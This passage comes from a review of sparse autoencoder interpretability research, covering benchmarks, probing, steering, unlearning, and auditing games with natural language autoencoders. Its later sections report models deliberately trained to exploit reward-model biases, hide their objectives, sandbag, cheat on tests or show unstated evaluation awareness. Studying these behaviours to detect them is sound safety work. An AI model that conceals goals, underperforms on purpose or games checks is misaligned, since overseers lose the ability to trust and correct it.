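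The results confirm that the small movements matter. Starting from the same kind of random directions, BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.43 with a fully frozen decoder and 0.79 with a soft-frozen one. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves 0.31 for u, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, while probing barely changed. They suggest that SAEs may be "lazy" learners, which reduce their error through small adjustments and never find new directions. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions were still near their starting points. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, and the small adjustments could still be meaningful.

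A metric can distinguish trained SAEs from random controls and still not show whether training found the right features. Explained variance separated fully trained SAEs from the controls more reliably than any other measure here, but in the synthetic tests it was about the same for SAEs that recovered 43% of the features as for SAEs that recovered 7%.

### Whether there is one true set of features

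The synthetic scores only make sense if there is a list of features to recover. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different latents, which casts doubt on whether SAEs find such a list in language models. A latent that appears in one run but not the next is harder to regard as a discovery about the model.

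Lazy training could partly explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different dictionaries. Random starting directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and no direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with two perpendicular ones, because the squares of the two similarities cannot add up to more than 1. So if latents stay near their starting points, different seeds have to give different dictionaries. Two SAEs could also learn different, equally correct sets of features because there are too many for either to learn them all.

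Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent's recurrence across runs does not validate its meaning. Absorption, for example, could recur because it lowers the training loss.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger SAEs split the latents of smaller ones into narrower latents, or recombine them. SAEs therefore don't find a canonical set of features, meaning one right way to divide up a model's activations whatever the size of the dictionary.

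Suppose each activation describes an object with one of three colours and one of three shapes, and each colour and shape is represented by a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the others. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, reconstructs every activation with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination such as "red square", needs only one active latent. This lowers the L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, so training would push an SAE with room for nine latents towards the second dictionary. That SAE would have no latent for "red" alone, although its three latents for red objects would each point partly in the red direction.

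The activations alone don't make six latents right and nine wrong. Later layers might, if they used colour without regard to shape. The purpose of the analysis might too, since someone auditing a model for its use of colour needs a latent for red. On this view, the number of latents is a choice, like the scale of a map, and MCC has no exact equivalent for a language model.

However, true features may exist even if latents are unstable. Three of Korznikov and colleagues' four designs failed to recover features that certainly existed, and a better design found nearly all of them. SAEs with different seeds or sizes would learn different latents if there were no canonical features, but also if SAEs were bad at finding them. In either case, the latents of any one SAE can't be treated as the definitive list.

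### Whether synthetic data assumes the theory

SynthSAEBench and the test with 3,200 features both build activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure real activations have under the superposition hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong about language models, an SAE that passes these tests may still fail on real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when the hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

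Even when a method fails on synthetic data, we can infer that it would fail on a real model only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one, and nobody knows whether that is so. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they cannot tell how many features a real model has, or how strongly these are correlated. They estimate that the features in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If the real number is much smaller, the benchmark may be too hard. Features overlap even more in the 3,200-feature test, where a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of around 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

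Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the hypothesis. Their results show that current SAEs would struggle even if the hypothesis were true, but not that it is true. In real models, the SAEs could be inadequate and the hypothesis false. Some concepts may lie along curves or surfaces that no single direction can capture, and the benchmark doesn't yet include such concepts.

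The best evidence that the results carry over to language models is that the benchmark reproduces several patterns found there. Matryoshka SAEs have better latents but worse reconstruction, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform nearly equally, and SAEs do worse than probes. The overall ranking also held under changes to the correlations, the depth of the family trees and the frequencies of the features. Part of the agreement with language models is built in, because the designers included family trees and correlations after earlier work had linked both to SAE failures.

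Board-game models avoid the objection because they learn to represent the board in their activations during training, without a researcher choosing how. However, they cover only a narrow set of facts. Networks built with known circuits provide answers about computations instead of features. To test the theory as well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose generating activations under several rival theories and checking which activations make SAEs behave as they do on language models.

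## Usefulness on tasks with a known target

Researchers can also judge SAEs by how much they help with downstream tasks, which doesn't require knowing a model's true features. A downstream task is one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging dangerous requests or making a chatbot talk about baseball. If SAEs have found something real about how a model works, they should presumably help with some of these tasks.

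When researchers choose in advance which concept to detect or change, they can easily score success. But they can also train simpler methods on labelled examples of that concept, so to be useful, an SAE has to beat those methods or add something to them.

### How the baseline decides the result

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on SAE latents slightly outperformed classifiers built on raw activations. Both kinds of classifier used the highest value that each latent or activation coordinate reached on any token in the prompt. Taking the maximum makes sense for latents, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) points out that a single activation coordinate probably has no special meaning.

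In their own tests, SAE probes that read only the last token of each prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%. They then built a better whole-prompt probe for raw activations:

score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + a₃(v·x₃) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations for each token, and v is a learned vector used to read the property from them. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1 and depend on a second learned vector, so the probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, which means more than half of the earlier wins had depended on a weak baseline.

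### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of how well SAEs detect harmful requests in user prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They had expected SAEs to have an advantage on this task.

A linear probe can use every coordinate of an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have latents for them. If so, a probe restricted to a few latents would be less able to learn these accidental differences and should generalise better to new kinds of prompts.

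The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training, and put alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used different prompt collections, jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for the final test.

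The team scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new kinds. A probe on the single best latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on roughly 5 to 20 latents did almost perfectly on the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

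The public SAEs' training data did not include the model's own replies in conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. In another experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. With the further-trained SAE, the drop on new prompts was 0.039. Some of the relevant information was therefore missing from the reconstructions before anyone selected any latents.

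Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or learned distorted versions of them. It may also have latents for the accidental patterns, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe select the relevant latents instead. They suspect a mixture of these and, in hindsight, were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

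The experiment made it hard for SAEs to beat the linear probe. The probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best tie with it. The probe had also benefited from the SAE, because the team had used latents to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and had then corrected the data. But neither fact explains why the SAE probes generalised badly. The team concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for an important task. This result alone would not have changed the team's plans, but together with negative results from other groups, it led the team to make basic SAE research a lower priority.

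### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same general idea on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a tweet is happy. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B, but the main ones also held for a Llama model. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

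They mainly asked whether adding SAE probes improves the set of methods a researcher already has. They picked the method with the best validation score, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added.

This test is better than comparing averages because a method can score lower on average and still be useful. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.05 below logistic regression on 90 of 100 datasets and 0.05 above it on the other 10. A researcher who can recognise those 10 from validation data should add the SAE probe, and the average AUC will rise by 0.005. Using validation data to choose the probe also guards against luck. If two probes are equally good but their scores vary at random, each will score higher on about half the datasets, and choosing the better one from the test scores would show an improvement that no user could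 obtain.

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Slightly worse when added to the baselines |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement over logistic regression |
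| Distribution shift | Test prompts in another language or altered in other ways (8 datasets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

With ample data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing them slightly reduced the average test score. For noisy labels and distribution shift, the validation data didn't represent the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

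One probe failed under distribution shift mainly because the relevant latent was much narrower than its description suggested. The task was to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Using a language model to rank the latents by relevance and dropping those that looked irrelevant raised the probe's AUC on French by only 0.024.

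Another promising result involved noisy labels. CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, seems to contain many errors, since a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of its labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA labelled correctly.

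Kantamneni and Engels had been more favourable to SAE probes in a blog post a few months before the paper. Using about 60 datasets, they reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 training examples, and did well with noisy labels. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit, but withdrew that recommendation when they published the paper. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly produced a promising result, and the advantage then disappeared when they were compared with a stronger baseline. Kantamneni and Engels had wanted SAEs to perform better than the baselines, so they had no obvious motive to search for stronger ones.

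The comparison may still favour the baselines a little, because the main experiments used layer 20, where the baselines performed best. One commenter on the post argued that researchers should be able to choose among several layers for each method. The reply was that this was fair but would probably make little difference.

### AxBench

Probes only detect concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering on 500 concepts taken from automated descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that contained it, and Gemma supplied 72 that did not. Some negative examples in the detection test used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another model rated the answers on the 0-to-2 steering score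 that Wang and colleagues later adopted.

Among the supervised methods, which used the labelled examples, difference in means uses the difference between the average activations with and without the concept as its direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it trains only a small addition to a model's weights. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept, or judged directly whether a text contained it.

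| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. SAEs did badly on both tasks, though for different reasons. In detection, choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the deficit came from bad descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated descriptions tend to be shallow and that this partly explains the poor results. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so even the better SAE result is weak evidence that the latent captures the concept.

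Better detection did not lead to better steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than SAEs. The claim that SAEs lose to linear probes is therefore true of detection but not of steering, where SAEs lost mainly to prompting and fine-tuning.

### Choosing better latents for steering

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly influence the output, and few do both. Strongly amplifying a Gemma 2 latent that was active on the word "primary" made the model write "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a latent for hair, at the right strength, produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

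To find latents of the second kind, they take the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most according to the logit lens. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of the token

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without

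The hair latent scored 0.81, and the "primary" latent scored 0.000005. Calculating these scores requires no labelled examples and little computation. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
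| SAE, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered results with the original study's scores. Relative to their own rerun, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the rest of the reported improvement may come from a different sample of instructions or from inconsistency in the model that rates the answers.

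Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent. The averages for the other methods still include the difficult concepts. Users can identify latents that will steer badly from the output score, but it doesn't give them a better latent for the same concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, worked on the labels instead. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each latent to the tag that best fit the posts where the latent was often active. After discarding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA but remained below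 prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is better evidence that SAEs contain directions that can steer a model. However, they started with the latents and kept only the concepts that matched them well. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't choose it by how well it matches a latent. Their tags were also easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them too. They also needed a large labelled collection to find the matches, which weakens one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they can be trained without labels.

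*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) is further evidence that the choice of latents matters for steering. It reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. Latents whose directions resemble that of a trained probe tend to steer about equally well, so a selection method could add them to the set.

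### Removing knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove some of a model's knowledge and leave the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They selected latents that were often active on texts about the subject and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a fixed negative value. Setting it to zero had almost no effect.

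The baseline was RMU, which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on dangerous texts while preserving them on other texts. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method increased prediction loss on ordinary web text less than RMU did, but it did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, which is the measure most users would care about. RMU may not have removed the knowledge cleanly, though, because one of the models answered "A" to 62% of the multiple-choice questions after RMU, compared with 25% before.

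Later SAE methods have done better. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the rule for setting latents and reports that the model keeps more of its safe knowledge than with either RMU or the original SAE method. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) argues more broadly that fine-tuning methods take more computation and often perform worse when developers remove several subjects one after another. For image generators, *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses labels to tie each concept to one latent. It scored 91.5% on a test of removing objects, compared with 82.3% for an earlier SAE method. SalUn, which doesn't use an SAE, scored higher than SAEmnesia on objects but lower when the test also included artistic styles.

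### From losing to a baseline to giving up

These results suggest a general argument against SAE research:

1. If SAEs capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with tasks that depend on those concepts.
2. Detecting harmful intent, steering and unlearning are tasks of this kind.
3. In fair comparisons, SAEs did worse than simpler methods and added nothing to them.
4. Better SAEs or different tasks would not change this.
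5. SAE research is therefore not worth pursuing.

Smith and colleagues think the field has invested too much in SAEs, but they expect SAEs to remain useful for some purposes and would welcome work on their specific flaws. There is strong evidence that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at probing. For steering, the evidence depends on the baseline and on how researchers choose latents, although prompting has performed best in every comparison here.

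Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than a linear probe. According to Marks, the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim specific to SAEs. Marks also regards a linear probe as a non-interpretability method when nobody examines the direction it finds. On this view, an SAE's loss to such a probe suggests that the task had little need for interpretability. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

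Labelled tasks may also favour probes. A linear probe learns the concept that the labels define, but the model may use a slightly different one. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter called this hypothetical concept "schmarmful intent". An SAE that found it would score worse than a probe on human labels, even though it described the model better. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a good objection if the aim is to understand the model, but a company that wants to block harmful requests needs the human concept, which a probe can learn with little compute.

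The claim that better SAEs would not help is the hardest to defend, because it concerns methods that don't exist yet. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the usual improvements in reconstruction may not be enough. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) think the problem is how SAEs learn their dictionaries, and give a theoretical reason to expect more from sparse methods. If a model has a million features, with 100 active at a time, then ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has about 4,000 dimensions.

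They tested this on artificial activations that combined features in ways that never occurred during training. Their nonlinear method was FISTA, an older algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions separately for each input. With the correct dictionary, a classifier using FISTA's output was about 97% accurate. With an SAE's dictionary, FISTA recovered the features only slightly better than the SAE's own encoder, so the dictionary was the main problem. When they also used FISTA to learn a dictionary, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for linear probes. With several thousand features, this method also failed to learn a good dictionary.

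On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the FISTA method averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These tests didn't include new combinations of concepts, where FISTA should have its largest advantage. The result supports further work on learning better dictionaries, but a lead of 0.2 percentage points is little reason for users to switch from linear probes.

SAEs may be more useful when nobody has the labels a probe needs. One such use is open-ended discovery, where researchers don't know what they are looking for. Marks puts more weight on cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that guesses occupations from biographies may rely on gender. Marks and colleagues used an SAE to find latents that seemed related to gender and removed their influence, without any examples that separated gender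 from occupation.

A simple baseline that deletes gendered words from the biographies later did well on this task too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that the method would work on a harder one. The baseline worked because gender shows up in particular words, which may not be true of other unwanted influences. Another commenter doubted that such cases will matter in practice, because developers willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect labels instead.

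## Usefulness for discovering what nobody specified

Nobody can train a linear probe for a concept they haven't thought to label, such as a model's hidden aim of pleasing the software that graded it during training. The tests in which probes outperformed SAEs therefore don't show whether SAEs can help find such concepts. Identifying the concept is the hard part, though a probe would probably detect it better than an SAE afterward.

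A fair test of a discovery technique should compare it with what an investigator could do without it, such as questioning the model, searching its training data or guessing. The technique's score should depend on what investigators find and how much effort they waste.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this distinction explains why some results on SAEs are so negative and others so positive. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept and the SAE has to detect it or act on it. An example is checking whether a headline mentions dogs. In discovery, the concept is the output, as when a researcher asks what popular headlines have in common. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher may not have known predicts clicks.

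Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, such as news headlines.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click.
3. Have a language model describe those latents, and treat each description as a hypothesis.

This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or simply prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful.

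The method can work with unreliable latents because researchers don't need them after the third step. If a latent for questions misses a third of all questions, a detector built on it misses them too. But a researcher who wants to know whether questions attract clicks can label the headlines without using the latent.

That check catches false hypotheses but not missing ones. If absorption has left an SAE without a clean latent for an important concept, that concept may never appear on the list. The evidence is also weaker for language models than for collections of text. Peng and colleagues' main example for language models is Anthropic researchers' discovery that Claude plans its rhymes in advance. Intervention experiments confirmed the planning, but Peng and colleagues report no comparison with another way of discovering it.

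### The first auditing game

To score discovery, researchers need a secret that they know and the investigators don't. In an auditing game, one group deliberately trains a hidden objective or flaw into a model, and other people try to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit the flaws of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training:

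1. The model read invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The documents attributed these findings to a fictional Oxford study.
2. Further training taught it to act on most of the biases in its answers.
3. It also learned to conceal the objective when questioned.

An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only one of dozens of odd behaviors. To win, the auditor has to identify the objective behind them.

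Three of four human teams succeeded. The three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. SAEs helped, but the SAE used in the game had been trained on the invented documents.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 follow-up, replaced the teams with a language-model agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text.

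The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by finding incriminating documents. That is useful to a company that holds the data, but ordinary text search requires fewer resources. This use of the SAE is much less helpful if the relevant documents are rare or if no particular document caused the behaviour.

The open-source replication, which used a Llama model, gives slightly more encouraging evidence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues applied a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents. One of its 20 strongest latents at the start of the assistant's turn was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed text about the Oxford study. Two methods based only on the model's output had failed. But in the original Llama model, the same latent mostly responds to chemistry and technology, so an auditor might have dismissed it, and nobody ran a blind game to test this.

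### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE describes an activation using a fixed list of latents, which somebody then has to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word's vector and writes a text z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor R reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the following loss small:

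loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's choice of words provides no gradient, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It generates several texts for each activation, and those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors receive higher rewards.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from that style. Explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely reduced explained variance, so there was little sign of a code.

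Researchers tested the method on the rhyme example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the text describing Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the references from rabbits to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions of the text, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. This worked about half the time, producing second lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

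### What auditors found with them

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA texts described the user as a Russian speaker well before the only plausible clue, the word "vodka", appeared. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples.

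In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent influences an answer, supported this account.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The rate also moved in the expected direction when researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or against evaluation awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) replies that a state representing "this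 prompt looks artificial" would produce the same results. The evidence shows that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues again used the model with the hidden preference for chocolate, this time as a test with a known answer. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with different sets of tools. The NLA and a comparison SAE were trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents. With NLAs and no access to the training data, the agent found the root cause 12 to 15% of the time. Without NLAs, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs found latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

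NLAs still helped when the agent could search all the training data, but they added nothing when it could search only the part that contained the invented documents, where text search alone did well. With all the data available, the agent apparently assumed the problem came from later training and looked there first. A better search strategy might therefore replace some of what NLAs contributed.

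Two details make the result less impressive. The researchers had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules gave it too little. The change may be reasonable, but it favours tools like theirs. A 15% success rate also means that only about one run in seven succeeds, and in a real audit nobody would know which report was right.

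### Explanations that invent details

NLAs and SAEs both learn by reconstructing activations, but only NLAs helped in this game. Reconstruction accuracy also wouldn't have been a reliable way to judge which NLAs were most informative. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of whether its texts contained known information. Differences between the models could explain some of this result.

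Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a text can identify an activation without explaining it, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The texts could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the texts did. Chalnev took the 95.7% as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

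The texts contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the output of four public NLAs into separate claims and compared each with the text the model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA instead wrote "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two look a little like the right name, which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

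The same texts were informative enough that a language model that saw only the NLA's output could pick the true continuation of the source from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, usefulness and false claims both increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count false claims. Lek and colleagues also tried a reward based on how well a text narrows down the range of possible activations, which kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

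A strict judge checking claims against the source text could count "The next line will end in 'rabbit'" as invented because it isn't in the prompt, even though it is the kind of thing an investigator hopes to learn. Claims about the model's plans or motives are the most valuable and the hardest to check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also look for independent confirmation, and the language-switching case is convincing because they found the faulty training examples. They needed the NLA only for clues about where to look, which is also how Peng and colleagues' method uses the SAE.

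### Interpretability tools against black-box tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the broadest of these comparisons, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents about it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten predictions. It succeeded if any prediction was right.

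With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. One removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. When a second language model supplied varied texts to continue, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Similar help with writing the user's next message gave 53.2%, and similar help with forcing the first words of an answer gave 51.6%.

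The interpretability tools included SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on how the target had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of interpretability tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 |
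| Example conversations | Imitating evasive answers | About 0 |
| Documents | Also penalised for confessing | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Also penalised for confessing | −3.8 |

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types, although they helped with particular behaviours. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool.

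The agent caused some of the failures. For a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues. AuditBench didn't include NLAs among its tools, so it doesn't show how they would compare.

### Counting false leads and cost

A success rate leaves out much of what matters to an investigator. AuditBench gives full credit for one correct prediction even if it comes with nine wrong ones. False leads affect the score only by wasting the agent's time. This happened with a steering method meant to make models more honest, which produced confessions to misconduct the models had never been trained to commit. The success rate fell to 22.3%.

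Every model in AuditBench also has a hidden behavior, so an auditor who always reports a problem is never wrong. Including models without hidden behaviors makes it possible to count false alarms. Anthropic has run a blind auditing game with three sabotaging models and two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box methods did not reliably identify the underperforming models.

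Techniques also vary widely in how much compute they need. The reinforcement-learning stage for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering every token of a long transcript is impractical. A fair comparison would give a black-box investigator the same budget and let the investigator with interpretability tools use the black-box ones too, since anyone who can read a model's activations can also talk to it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends this.

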